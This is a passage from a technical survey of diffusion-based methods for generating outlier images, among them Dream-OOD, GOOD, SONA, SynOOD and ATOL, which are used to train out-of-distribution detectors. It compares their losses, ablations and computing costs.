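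Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *GOOD* that a small change to the embedding can cause a large and unpredictable change in the picture, so that some of Dream-OOD's outliers have nothing to do with the class and others are indistinguishable from ID pictures. Du and colleagues had reported these two failures for a simpler baseline, which adds noise to the class name's embedding. Gao, Liu and colleagues attribute them to Dream-OOD itself, but they give example pictures and don't count how often each failure occurs.

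The interpolation experiment suggests a reason, since points between two class names tended to decode into ordinary ID images rather than mixtures of the two classes. Stable Diffusion therefore seems to generate much the same image across a wide region of embeddings and then switch fairly abruptly. Noise of a fixed length can stay inside such a region in one direction and go far beyond it in another. Doorenbos and colleagues similarly say that a good perturbation should land where the diffusion model switches from valid ID images to OOD ones, and that earlier methods used heuristics that often miss this boundary.

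One response to these failures is to sample more carefully, as NCIS does. Another is to stop relying on the embedding to control the image, as GOOD and the editing methods do.

### Does an outlier have to be a picture?

Decoding would be unnecessary if the classifier could learn just as well from an earlier representation, such as a feature vector. Du and colleagues argue that images contain detail that feature vectors lack, and that realistic images are better constrained because they stay closer to what natural images look like.

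Gao, He and Pu (2024), in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, take the opposite view, that outliers in pixel space may complicate training. Their method, Outlier Aware Learning (OAL), runs Stable Diffusion but stops at the latent, before the decoder turns it into pixels. It works as follows:

1. Compute features of the training pictures with a pretrained vision transformer, a large image network.
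2. Find edge features by k-NN distance and add Gaussian noise, much as in Dream-OOD.
3. Use the results in place of token embeddings to condition Stable Diffusion 1.4, and keep the latents.
4. Average each latent over its channels and rows, which leaves one number per column.
5. Map these numbers into the classifier's feature space with a small network, and train the classifier to make its ID features statistically independent of them.

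OAL uses only 300 latents, which took half an hour to generate, compared with 10.1 hours for Dream-OOD's 100,000 pictures. That is six seconds per latent and 0.36 seconds per picture, although the rates aren't directly comparable because the hardware differed. The time saved comes from making fewer outliers, not from skipping the decoder, which runs only once per picture while the denoiser runs many times.

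The component tests on CIFAR-100 give little evidence that the latents help. In the table, "distillation" means training the classifier to imitate the vision transformer, and "feature outliers" are the noisy vectors from step 2. Each figure is an average over six sets of OOD images.

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.8% | 80.9% |
| Distillation | 51.5% | 83.5% |
| Distillation and feature outliers | 48.7% | 84.4% |
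| Distillation, feature outliers and latents (best of three runs) | 47.0% | 84.9% |
| Distillation, feature outliers and latents (mean of three runs) | 51.3% | 83.4% |
| Feature outliers and latents, no distillation | 55.9% | 80.1% |

Gao, He and Pu credit the latents with the improvement from 48.7% to 47.0%, but the 47.0% is from the best of three runs. The mean of 51.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, is hardly different from the result with distillation alone. Without distillation, the two kinds of outlier together did no better than ordinary training. OAL had a much lower FPR95 than Dream-OOD's published results on house numbers and scenes and a much higher one on textures, but the two methods used different classifiers.

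These results don't show that pictures are necessary either, because OAL is a poor test of what latents can do. A latent for a 512-by-512 picture has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and the averaging reduces them to 64, so most of the detail is lost before it reaches the classifier. OAL also has no counterpart to Dream-OOD's alignment loss. The transformer's features have as many coordinates as a token embedding, but nothing relates the two sets of coordinates, so the pictures may be only weakly related to the classes.

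Du and colleagues' argument about detail applies to feature vectors but not to full latents, because the decoder computes the picture from the latent alone, so the picture can't contain information that the latent lacks. Pictures still have two advantages. People can look at them, and the classifier accepts them at its first layer, so training on them can adjust every layer. Measuring how much these advantages help would require training the same classifier on the same outliers as pictures, as full latents and as feature vectors.

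### GOOD: steering each denoising step

GOOD (NeurIPS 2025) keeps the prompt unchanged and steers Stable Diffusion as it generates the image. After each denoising step, it uses an ordinary ID classifier to measure how unfamiliar the emerging image is, then shifts the image to make it more unfamiliar. GOOD doesn't need to train the classifier further or learn a separate embedding space.

The classifier learned from clean pictures, so it would be unreliable on a half-denoised one. GOOD therefore uses the denoiser's current guess at the finished picture. If $x_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$ and $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, the guess is

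$$x_{0|t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from the noise schedule and says how much of the original signal is left. The program shrinks the guessed picture to the classifier's input size, computes a score $G$, and traces back how each part of the latent affects it.

GOOD has two choices of $G$. Image-level guidance uses the energy score, whose gradient is

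$$\nabla_x E(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x)\,\nabla_x f_k(x).$$

The energy gradient weights each logit's gradient by the probability of its class. Suppose the logits for *hen*, *jellyfish* and *ladybug* are 9, 3 and 1. The probability of *hen* is 0.997, so a step up the energy gradient mainly lowers the *hen* logit. Once the *hen* logit has fallen to 3, *hen* and *jellyfish* each have a probability of 0.47, and the next step lowers both logits about equally. By then the energy has risen from −9.0 to −3.8.

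This avoids a weakness of BOOD, which only requires the predicted class to change. Swapping the logits of *hen* and *jellyfish* would meet that requirement, but the energy would still be −9.0, so the swap would not improve GOOD's objective.

Feature-level guidance uses the k-NN distance instead. Let $h$ be the classifier's feature vector for the picture, $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$ the same vector scaled to length 1, $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the picture, and $z_{(k)}$ the $k$-th nearest training embedding. The gradient of the distance $D_k = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$ is

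$$\nabla_x D_k(x) = \frac{1}{D_k\,\lVert h\rVert}\;J^\top (I - zz^\top)(z - z_{(k)}).$$

The last factor points from the neighbour to the picture. The matrix $I - zz^\top$ removes the part that would only lengthen $h$, which has no effect on $z$. GOOD's paper gives a simpler formula, $2J^\top(z - z_{(k)})/\lVert h\rVert$, which is the gradient of the squared distance with $\lVert h\rVert$ held constant. The two gradients have similar directions when the neighbour is close, but the paper's version shrinks with the distance, so it pushes least on the pictures most typical of the class.

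Following the gradient of an image classifier can also produce adversarial images, with changes too small for people to see. Two parts of GOOD work against this. It averages the classifier's response over slightly noisy copies of the guess, which should dampen directions that depend on fine pixel patterns, and each later denoising step moves the image back towards what Stable Diffusion would generate. The paper gives the smoothing strength as 0.1 for one dataset and 0.001 for the other, but two passages in its appendix contradict each other on which value belongs to which dataset.

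### The two step sizes and the class prompt

GOOD applies the gradient in two places. With $\alpha_t$ for the share of signal that survives a single noising step, the update is

$$x_{t-1} = \text{ordinary step} + \frac{\rho_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t} G(x_{0|t}) + \mu_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\nabla_{x_{0|t}} G(x_{0|t}).$$

The $\mu_t$ term changes the guessed picture directly. The $\rho_t$ term changes the noisy latent, so its gradient has to pass back through the denoiser. For an ideal denoiser, this multiplies the gradient by the covariance of the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy one, which preserves changes that are plausible under the diffusion model and shrinks others. For example, it might preserve a change to the shape of a comb but would suppress a faint speckle. Both step sizes increase as the picture becomes clearer.

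Increasing $\rho$ changed the histograms of the generated pictures' energies more than increasing $\mu$ did. Gao, Liu and colleagues think this is because the covariance gives more accurate directions.

The text prompt is ordinary, such as "A high-quality image of the hen". Without it, Stable Diffusion could draw anything, and most of its pictures would be too remote to be much use for training the classifier. Gao, Liu and colleagues describe the prompt as choosing a starting point near the class, but in their algorithm it also conditions the denoiser at every step. It therefore keeps pulling the image towards *hen* while the classifier's gradient pushes it away, and the balance between the two determines how unusual the final picture looks.

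### Why GOOD mixes 25 settings

GOOD builds on a general technique called training-free guidance, which normally involves searching for the step sizes that produce the best-looking images. For outliers, no step size is obviously best, because small steps can leave the images in-distribution and large steps can make them too easy to reject.

Gao, Liu and colleagues therefore use a range of settings. For image-level guidance, $\rho$ and $\mu$ each take the values 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. They generate five pictures per class for each of the 25 combinations, which gives 12,500 pictures across 100 classes. For feature-level guidance, they set $\rho = \mu$ and generate 15 pictures per class at each of seven values from 0.2 to 4, which gives 10,500. The combined set ranges from pictures that barely differ from the class to nearly abstract ones.

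On ImageNet-100, image-level guidance alone lowered FPR95 from 48.7% to 32.2%, feature-level guidance alone lowered it to 32.9%, and the two together lowered it to 30.8%. Either kind of guidance works on its own, and combining them adds little. The rest of GOOD's headline improvement comes from a new test-time score. All three guidance runs mixed step sizes, and the component table has no run with a single step size. The support for mixing is therefore the argument and the energy histograms, rather than a measured improvement in detection.

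*Bad-OOD* (2026) generates outlier embeddings with a different kind of diffusion model, calibrates a classifier to tell them from ID data, and finds that the outliers with middling confidence are the most informative. This points towards selecting outliers instead of mixing settings. If the finding also holds for GOOD's images, many of those from the weakest and strongest settings add little, and some from the weakest settings do harm. However, mixing doesn't require knowing in advance which settings give middling outliers, and those settings may differ between classes.

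A guided picture takes about 5.7 times as long to generate as an unguided one. GOOD generates 23,000 guided pictures, which takes about as long as generating 131,000 unguided ones, somewhat more than the 100,000 that Dream-OOD generates. But GOOD avoids the 8.2 hours that Dream-OOD needs to train its encoder.

### What the guided pictures show

Image-level guidance changes the whole scene, producing surreal colours, odd materials and distorted outlines. Feature-level guidance keeps the picture realistic but adds rare features, such as strange fur on a cat or an unfamiliar posture in a bird. In hens, it often changes the comb, feathers and claws.

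Gao, Liu and colleagues also tested the direction of the guidance in a smaller experiment, using a classifier trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to steer a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. In a two-dimensional plot, pictures steered towards low energy clustered around the five known classes, while those steered towards high energy moved away from them. So the gradient affects more than invisible pixel patterns, at least with this small model.

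It is less clear whether the generated images are out of distribution, since a bird in an unfamiliar posture is still a bird. For the CIFAR-100 class *mouse*, GOOD's outliers range from realistic mice to cartoons and symbols. Gao, Liu and colleagues want this variety because they count changes of style and domain as distribution shifts, and they criticise Dream-OOD for varying only the meaning. But a cartoon mouse still shows a known class, so it isn't an outlier by the main benchmarks' definition. A detector trained on such images may learn to reject drawings of mice, which would suit a system meant to classify only photographs but would be an error in one meant to recognise mice however they appear.

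### SONA: replacing the object in a real picture

GOOD and Dream-OOD both start from random noise, so an outlier's background, lighting and composition can all differ from the training data. A classifier can recognise the outlier by any of these differences without learning what distinguishes the object. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) gives the example of a detector that confuses a leopard with a gazelle because both stand in grassland. Its method, SONA, starts from a real training image and tries to replace only the content that determines the image's class, keeping the rest, which the paper calls "nuisance" information.

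SONA first adds noise to the picture's latent up to a random step $\tilde T$ between 1 and 50. It then denoises from there with Stable Diffusion 2, using a modified form of classifier-free guidance. The basic quantity is the difference that a text $c$ makes to the predicted noise:

$$\psi(z_t, c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

Where this difference is large, the text matters a lot to what appears. SONA marks the positions with the largest differences as the semantic region $M_S(c)$ and those with the smallest as the nuisance region $M_N(c)$. For a picture of a barn that should become an airliner, it adds three terms to the unguided prediction at each step:

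- $-M_S(\text{barn}) \odot \psi(\text{barn})$ pushes the semantic region away from *barn*.
- $M_N(\text{barn}) \odot \psi(\text{barn})$ steers the nuisance region as the original label would, to preserve it.
- $M_S(\text{airliner}) \odot (1 - M_N(\text{barn})) \odot \psi(\text{airliner})$ draws an airliner, but leaves the barn picture's nuisance region alone.

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position, so each term acts only inside its mask.

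Yoon and colleagues tested the terms on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where "near" and "far" refer to OOD images that do and don't resemble the known classes:

| Guidance | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same guidance everywhere | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| Remove *barn* | 83.7% | 93.4% |
| Remove *barn*, add *airliner* everywhere it matters | 82.6% | 93.9% |
| Remove *barn*, add *airliner* outside the nuisance region | 84.6% | 94.2% |
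| All three terms | 88.4% | 95.9% |

Protecting the nuisance region from the new object improves near-OOD detection by two points, which supports the idea behind the method. The preservation term, in the last row, brings the largest improvement, 3.8 points. This is harder to explain, because the term acts only where $\psi$ is smallest and so should change the prediction very little. Its effect may build up over many steps, but Yoon and colleagues don't show how.

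Because the random stopping step $\tilde T$ is uniform between 1 and 50, about one picture in ten gets five steps or fewer. Such a picture has little noise to remove and so little room to change, and the barn may still be there when the classifier learns to reject the picture. Yoon and colleagues say that the first term prevents this, and they found that the perceptual difference between the original and the edited picture hardly depends on $\tilde T$. But a picture can look different and still contain the barn. Even so, random stopping gave better detection than any fixed step, so any such errors didn't outweigh the benefit of variety.

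SONA needs a name for the new object, and its main experiments use the 800 ImageNet classes outside the ID set. Du and colleagues used a similar list of other class names, and detection fell below the baseline. The results may differ because Du and colleagues generated their images from scratch, so the images differed from the training data in every respect, while SONA puts the new object in a familiar scene. Taking SONA's names from classes close to the ID set, from distant ones, or from a large collection of web captions changed near-OOD AUROC by only about a point.

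### SynOOD: prompts about the background, and an energy loss

SynOOD also edits real pictures, but it doesn't choose a new object by name. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use three existing models:

1. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, lists what it sees in the picture apart from the main object. For a panda, the list might be "bamboo", "tourist", "leaf" and "railing".
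2. A version of Stable Diffusion 2 made for inpainting, which normally fills in a masked part of a picture, receives this list as its prompt. The mask covers the entire picture, so every part can change. The process starts from a partly noised version of the original, which preserves some of its layout.
3. An ordinary classifier computes the energy of the result. The program adjusts the starting noise to raise that energy and generates the picture again, three times in all.

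The prompt thus asks for everything in the scene except the panda, and the energy discourages whatever still looks like one.

Only the starting noise changes between rounds, and denoising then runs as usual, whereas GOOD alters the latent after every denoising step. In principle, the gradient has to be backpropagated through all the denoising steps, which would take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues replace that part of the calculation with a constant, so they use the gradient for the finished picture as if it applied directly to the noise. This is a crude approximation, but they report that the loss falls quickly.

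The published loss has a sign error. With the temperature set to 1, the loss is a constant minus $\log\sum_i e^{g_i(x)}$, where the $g_i$ are the classifier's logits. Minimising it raises the logits and makes the picture look more in-distribution, which is the opposite of what the text describes. Changing the minus sign before the logarithm to a plus gives the intended effect. GOOD's appendix has a similar error, where it equates $\exp(E)$ with the sum of exponentials instead of its inverse. Anyone implementing either method from the formulas should check that the energy rises.

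The examples show that "near" can cover a wide range of changes. Flowers replace lipsticks in the same setting and are clearly not lipsticks. An hourglass against a blue background becomes a blue sky with clouds and vines. A cheeseburger is separated into its ingredients, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still a cheeseburger.

Li and colleagues use the pictures to fine-tune a detector based on CLIP, which compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a large set of other words. On ImageNet, the detector's average FPR95 was 25.4% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on pictures generated from the other words lowered it to 21.9%, and fine-tuning on SynOOD's edited pictures lowered it to 14.3%. Starting from real pictures seems much better than starting from words, though the two sets also differ in the prompt and the energy loss. A run with the editing but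 without the energy loss would show whether the gradient improves detection enough to justify the extra computation.

### FodFoM: from pictures to captions and back

FodFoM, a 2024 method that avoids Dream-OOD's problem with class names of several words, uses the image-captioning model BLIP-2 to describe the training images. CLIP's text encoder turns these captions into embeddings, from which FodFoM derives outlier embeddings. Stable Diffusion then uses the outlier embeddings to generate images that are meant to resemble the training data but differ from it in meaning. Gao, Liu and colleagues therefore group FodFoM with Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD as methods that have to build an embedding space and sample from it before generating images.

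A caption gives more context than a class name. For example, "a hen standing on a snowy fence" includes the snow and the fence as well as the hen, so an outlier made from it can keep the setting. But a caption leaves out anything its writer didn't mention, including most of the texture and lighting that SONA is designed to preserve. FodFoM also still makes the change in an embedding, so its pictures can likewise change too little or too much.

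FodFoM also makes a second kind of outlier without a generator. It uses an object detector to find the known object in a training picture, then blurs the object, leaving only the background. These pictures teach the classifier that a farmyard alone isn't evidence of a hen. The classifier may instead learn to detect the blur, much as the one Hendrycks and colleagues trained on noisy images learned to detect the noise.

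### What each method holds fixed

Whatever a method holds fixed can't help the classifier to tell outliers from training pictures, so the choice largely determines what the classifier learns.

| Method | Starts from | Held fixed | Changed | What should take the picture out of its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | Random noise | The rest of the prompt | The vector for the class name | Distance from the training embeddings |
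| OAL | Random noise | As in Dream-OOD | A vector from a vision transformer | Distance from the training features |
| GOOD | Random noise | The prompt, including the class name | The latent at every step | The classifier's energy or k-NN distance |
| SONA | A real picture | The parts least related to the class | The parts most related to it | The name of another class |
| SynOOD | A real picture | Rough layout and the other things in the scene | The main object and the starting noise | A prompt without the object, and the classifier's energy |
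| FodFoM (captions) | A caption | Much of the described scene | The caption's embedding | Distance in the embedding space |
| FodFoM (blurring) | A real picture | The background | The object | The blur |

SONA and the blurred pictures preserve the most of the training pictures. If their edits work as intended, the classifier has to rely on the object, which is what near-OOD detection requires. Dream-OOD preserves much less. Its outliers can differ from the training pictures in framing, colour and background, and a classifier that relies on those differences may detect remote outliers well and near ones badly. GOOD keeps the class name and is designed to vary everything else, so it is the method most likely to teach the classifier to reject an unusual picture of a known class.

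Even the editing methods can't hold everything fixed, because Stable Diffusion's autoencoder leaves slight traces in the edited pictures. Passing the ID pictures through the same autoencoder before training would remove this difference.

The last column also matters because GOOD and SynOOD rely on a classifier to determine what is unfamiliar, and that classifier has the same kind of blind spots as the one they are meant to improve. If it is confident about a strange object because of a misleading feature, the energy gradient has to remove that feature, and may leave an image that the detector would already have flagged. If it has low confidence on white hens, a small push produces white hens with high energy, and training on them as outliers reinforces the mistake. SONA avoids this circularity by taking the new content from a list of names, but a person again has to supply that list and compare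 it with the known classes.

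## Training a classifier on generated outliers

Dream-OOD, NCIS, BOOD and GOOD make their pictures differently but train on them with essentially the same loss, which VOS had introduced for feature vectors. For each picture $x$, the classifier computes logits, and the logits give an energy $E(x)$. A small network $\phi$ with three layers reads this one number and returns a score $s(x) = \phi(E(x))$. Training minimises

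$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\log(1+e^{-s(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{gen}}}\big[\log(1+e^{s(x')})\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled ID pictures. The bracketed term is the loss of a two-way logistic classifier that separates real ID pictures from generated outliers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this loss. A high $s$ means "in-distribution", as in Du and colleagues' formulas.

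Sign conventions differ between the papers. In the VOS chapter of Du's thesis, $\phi$ is high for outliers. Gao and colleagues describe GOOD's $\phi$ as predicting how likely a picture is to be OOD, but their formula makes it high for ID pictures. Doorenbos and colleagues write that training gives ID pictures the higher energy, which reverses the usual definition.

### One ID picture and one outlier

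In the made-up example that introduced the energy score, the ID picture has logits 9, 3 and 1 and an energy of −9, and the outlier has logits 5, −1 and −3 and an energy of −5. Suppose $\phi$ has so far learned the rule $\phi(E) = -6 - E$.

| Picture | Energy | Score $s$ | Separation loss | Pull on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | −9 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 upwards |
| Outlier | −5 | −1 | 0.313 | 0.269 downwards |

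The outlier's gradient is almost six times as large because its score is closer to zero. This gradient passes back through $\phi$ and the energy into every layer of the classifier, and the resulting update mainly lowers the outlier's largest logit. The classification loss on the ID picture is only 0.003, so the total loss is 0.365 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.908 with $\beta = 2.5$, nearly all of it from the separation term. Once a network classifies its training pictures well, most of the remaining gradient on its weights comes from the outliers.

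This loss differs from the original outlier-exposure loss, which pushes an outlier's class probabilities towards uniform. Subtracting 1 from all three of the outlier's logits raises its energy to −4 and reduces its separation loss to 0.127, but its top class probability stays at 0.997. The maximum softmax probability may therefore be a poor outlier score for a network trained with this loss.

Du chose the logistic form to avoid some tuning. Liu and colleagues had separated the energies with a squared hinge loss, which needs hand-set energy thresholds for both ID data and outliers. In Du's loss, training $\phi$ determines the dividing line. Du calls the loss hyperparameter-free, which is fair for the loss itself, though its weight $\beta$ still needs tuning.

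### The score at test time

The detector keeps $\phi$ after training and uses the logistic output, $1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$, as its score. In the example this is 0.95 for the ID picture and 0.27 for the outlier. The classifier was trained to separate ID pictures from one particular set of generated outliers, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that a new picture has a 95% chance of being ID once the detector is in use.

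Since $\phi$ takes only the energy as input, it can't add information about the image. If $\phi$ always falls as the energy rises, thresholding it gives the same decisions as thresholding the energy. But the loss doesn't force $\phi$ to be decreasing. It could learn to accept only a middle band of energies, or even to accept high energies if the outliers happened to have low ones. A detector that discards $\phi$ and uses the raw energy relies on in-distribution images having lower energy than outliers. GOOD discards $\phi$ and combines the raw energy with a k-NN distance.

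### How much weight to give the outliers

Du and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 1.0 on ImageNet-100 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100. When they varied it on ImageNet-100, detection was best at 1.0 and got worse with much larger values. *BOOD* uses the same two settings and also reports that too much weight harms detection. But in GOOD's experiments, detection kept improving as the weight grew while ID accuracy gradually declined, so Gao and colleagues chose 2.5 as a compromise.

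Accuracy falls because a generated outlier for *hen* may still have feathers and a comb, so lowering its *hen* logit also lowers that logit for real hens with the same features. Detection also gets worse at high weights. One likely reason is that training then mostly rewards separating these particular outliers from the training data. The network can do this using any feature that distinguishes them, including traces of the generator that real outliers don't have.

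GOOD may have avoided this second problem because it fine-tunes a finished classifier with a learning rate of 0.0001, whereas Dream-OOD starts training at 0.1. Small steps leave most of the original features in place even when the outliers have a large weight. GOOD's k-NN distance may also have kept its detection performance from falling. Nobody has tested these explanations by varying $\beta$ under both training schedules.

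The table gives the weights and the classification accuracy on ID test pictures.

| Method | $\beta$, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | $\beta$, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | – | 87.6% | – | 79.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 1.0 | 87.5% | 2.5 | 78.9% |
| NCIS | 1.0 | 87.2% | 1.0 | 78.9% |
| BOOD | 1.0 | 87.9% | 2.5 | 78.0% |
| GOOD | 2.5 | 87.2% | 2.5 | – |

At these settings, training on outliers lowers accuracy by at most about a percentage point. GOOD's loss of 0.5 points on ImageNet-100 amounts to about 24 of the 5,000 validation pictures. Du and colleagues report two accuracies for the same network trained on ImageNet-100 without outliers, 87.6% in the detection experiments and 87.3% in the Dream-ID experiments, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Outliers can lower accuracy much more. With the GAN-based method of Lee and colleagues, accuracy was only 79.5%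 on ImageNet-100 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100.

### How many outliers

On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues compared Dream-OOD's 100,000 generated pictures with 300,000 real pictures that contain none of the known classes. The generated set gave a better FPR95 (40.3% against 54.3%), but the real set gave a better AUROC (91.3% against 90.2%). A generated set can therefore perform comparably to a real set three times its size.

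Doorenbos and colleagues varied the number of outliers for NCIS and found that the improvement follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in outliers reduces the error by the same proportion. If the first tenfold increase took FPR95 from 20% to 16%, the second would take it to 12.8%. Each further percentage point of improvement therefore requires many more images than the last.

The NCIS results suggest that adding more outliers helps little beyond a moderate number. With 6,400 outliers, or 64 per class, the best version of NCIS had an FPR95 of 12.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 10.8% in the headline result. If the headline run used 100,000 outliers, as in the Dream-OOD protocol it follows, then using about sixteen times as many outliers lowered FPR95 by two percentage points.

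On ImageNet-100 with the plain energy score, a classifier trained on GOOD's 23,000 outliers had an FPR95 of 30.8%, compared with 38.8% for one trained on Dream-OOD's 100,000. The content of the images can therefore matter more than their number.

### When some outliers are really in-distribution

All these methods probably produce some pictures that still show a known class. Zheng, Wang and colleagues call this "mistaken OOD generation" in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (2023). The larger the share of such pictures they mixed into the outliers, the worse FPR95 got.

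The separation loss shows where the harm comes from. For a network with unlimited data and capacity, the loss is smallest when

$$s(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the densities of the ID pictures and of everything labelled as an outlier. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the outliers are mistakes, drawn at random from the ID data, and that the genuine outliers have density $q$. Then $p_{\text{gen}} = (1-\pi)\,q + \pi\,p_{\text{in}}$. An ID picture unlike any genuine outlier scores $\log(1/\pi)$, which is 2.3 if a tenth of the outliers are mistakes. Without mistakes its score could grow without limit.

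The mistakes therefore shrink the gap in $s$ between ID pictures and outliers, but they don't change the order. As long as $\pi$ is below 1, $s$ still rises with $p_{\text{in}}/q$, so an ideal network would have the same AUROC and FPR95 as before. A real network is trained on limited data, and noise can more easily put pictures in the wrong order when the gap is smaller.

Mistakes are also unlikely to be a random sample of the ID data. Suppose that white hens make up 1% of the ID data but, because they lie in a sparse region, 5% of the generated outliers. An optimal classifier then gives a white hen a score of $\log(0.01/0.05) = -1.6$, and the detector rejects it. If the other mistakes are another 5% of the outliers, spread over the rest of the ID data, the pictures in the rest of the ID data score about 3.0. The detector may therefore reject almost every white hen without changing FPR95.

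The formula also suggests that BOOD's detector failed so badly when its "outliers" were decoded training embeddings because hardly any of $q$ was left. The loss then barely constrains the score of a genuine outlier, which can end up higher than the scores of ID data.

### ATOL: a second task with known labels

Zheng and colleagues don't try to generate only genuine outliers. Their method, ATOL (Auxiliary Task-based OOD Learning), gives the classifier a second detection task made entirely of generated pictures, where the construction determines which ones count as ID. It uses a GAN, whose generator turns a random vector into a picture:

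1. In the space of these random vectors, place one Gaussian cloud for each class. Vectors in the dense parts of the clouds become "auxiliary ID" examples, labelled by cloud. Vectors drawn from everywhere else become "auxiliary OOD" examples.
2. Adjust the generator so that vectors far apart give pictures far apart. This should stop the two groups from overlapping as pictures.
3. Train the classifier on the real ID pictures and on the auxiliary ID pictures with their labels, and push its class probabilities on the auxiliary OOD pictures towards uniform.
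4. At the same time, pull the features of each auxiliary ID picture towards those of real pictures with the same label.

The clouds are initially unrelated to the real classes, so the cloud labelled *horse* may produce pictures that look nothing like horses. Step 4 trains the network to treat them as horses anyway. The argument is that the auxiliary ID pictures then have the same features as real ID pictures, so auxiliary outliers, whose features differ from those of the auxiliary ID pictures, must also differ from real ID pictures in feature space.

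Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the classifier succeeds at both the auxiliary task and the alignment. Their result depends heavily on that assumption. If an auxiliary outlier looks exactly like a real horse, no classifier can give the two different features, and the mistake remains as training error.

Component tests show how much depends on keeping the two groups apart. The figures are average FPR95 over six sets of OOD images.

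| Version of ATOL | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.5% | 55.1% |
| Without aligning the features | 22.3% | 74.2% |
| Without the distance constraint on the generator | 41.1% | 82.8% |
| Auxiliary ID and OOD vectors overlap | 87.6% | 92.9% |

The best earlier GAN-based methods in the comparison reached an FPR95 of 26.7% on CIFAR-10 and 70.7% on CIFAR-100. ATOL beat them even with an untrained generator with random weights, reaching 20.8% and 65.7%. The method can therefore work with outliers that don't look like anything real. A stronger generator lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 further, to 36.7%.

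One reason for this success may be that both auxiliary groups come from the same generator. Its traces appear in pictures labelled ID as well as in outliers, so the classifier can't use them to tell the two apart. In Dream-OOD, every generated picture is an outlier, so the traces alone are enough to separate outliers from ID pictures. But ATOL's results aren't directly comparable with Dream-OOD's, because the network, the test sets and the score all differ, and Zheng and colleagues tuned their settings on validation sets of OOD images.

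SAL, described in Du's thesis, deals with unreliable outliers more directly. It starts from unlabelled pictures that may be ID or OOD, separates out the likely outliers, and trains a detector on those. The same kind of filter could screen generated pictures, but one that relies on the classifier to measure how unusual a picture is would keep the white hens.

In SynOOD, Li and colleagues use edited pictures as outliers to train a projection of CLIP's image features, so that difficult outliers match "negative labels", words that describe none of the known classes, more closely. They then refine the text features of those words. Training only these parts instead of a whole network should reduce the damage from images wrongly treated as outliers, but it also limits what the network can learn from good outliers.

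### Computing costs

Du and colleagues report that, for ImageNet-100, training the encoder takes 8.2 hours, generating the pictures 10.1 hours and training the final classifier 8.5 hours, for a total of 26.8 hours. An ordinary classifier takes 8.2 hours. The feature-space methods take about as long, at 8.2 hours for VOS and 8.4 for NPOS, and the GAN takes 13.4 hours. Making the pictures, including training the encoder, roughly triples the total time. Training the final classifier on them takes only about 20 minutes longer than training an ordinary one.

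*BOOD* gives much lower figures for the first stage:

| Method and source of the timing | Encoder | Sampling | Pictures | Final training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD, Du and colleagues | 8.2 h | – | 10.1 h | 8.5 h | 26.8 h |
| Dream-OOD, *BOOD* | 0.61 h | 0.05 h | 7.5 h | 8.5 h | 16.7 h |
| BOOD, *BOOD* | 0.62 h | 0.1 h | 7.5 h | 8.5 h | 16.7 h |

If the timings in *BOOD* are for CIFAR-100, that dataset's small images would explain the short encoder training, but then it's odd that the final training takes exactly as long as on ImageNet-100. Gao and colleagues say Dream-OOD takes more than 16 hours in total, but the three stages they list add up to much more than that.

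The hours are also hard to compare because they depend on the number of graphics cards. Du and colleagues averaged 0.36 seconds per picture, but a single RTX 2080 Ti, the card they used, needs several seconds for a picture of this size, so they probably ran many cards in parallel.

The hardware is clearer for NCIS. Doorenbos and colleagues needed 13 hours on eight A100 cards to embed CIFAR-100, before generating any outliers. That is 104 card-hours, or about 7.5 seconds per picture on one A100. At the same rate, embedding the roughly 130,000 training pictures of ImageNet-100 would take about 270 card-hours, though embedding only a fraction of them would take less.

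GOOD has no embeddings to compute, and its guided images, which are slower to generate, would take about 13 hours on Dream-OOD's hardware. Fine-tuning for 50 epochs, half as many as Dream-OOD trains for, might add another four hours. The total of about 17 hours is clearly shorter than Dream-OOD's, but having to train a classifier first would add 8.2 hours and leave very little saving.

ATOL takes much less time on CIFAR, with ten epochs of about 57 seconds each once the generator is ready. With all of these methods, nearly all the extra computation happens before deployment, because the finished detector doesn't run the diffusion model and $\phi$ adds almost nothing to the time needed to classify a picture. But changing the list of classes requires generating new outliers and training again.

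### Dream-ID: the same pipeline for extra training pictures

Dream-ID uses the same method to generate extra training pictures of the known classes instead of outliers, sampling from the dense parts of each cluster. Training uses only ordinary classification, without a separation loss. Du and colleagues generated 100,000 such pictures for ImageNet-100 and gave each competing augmentation method the same number of extra pictures.

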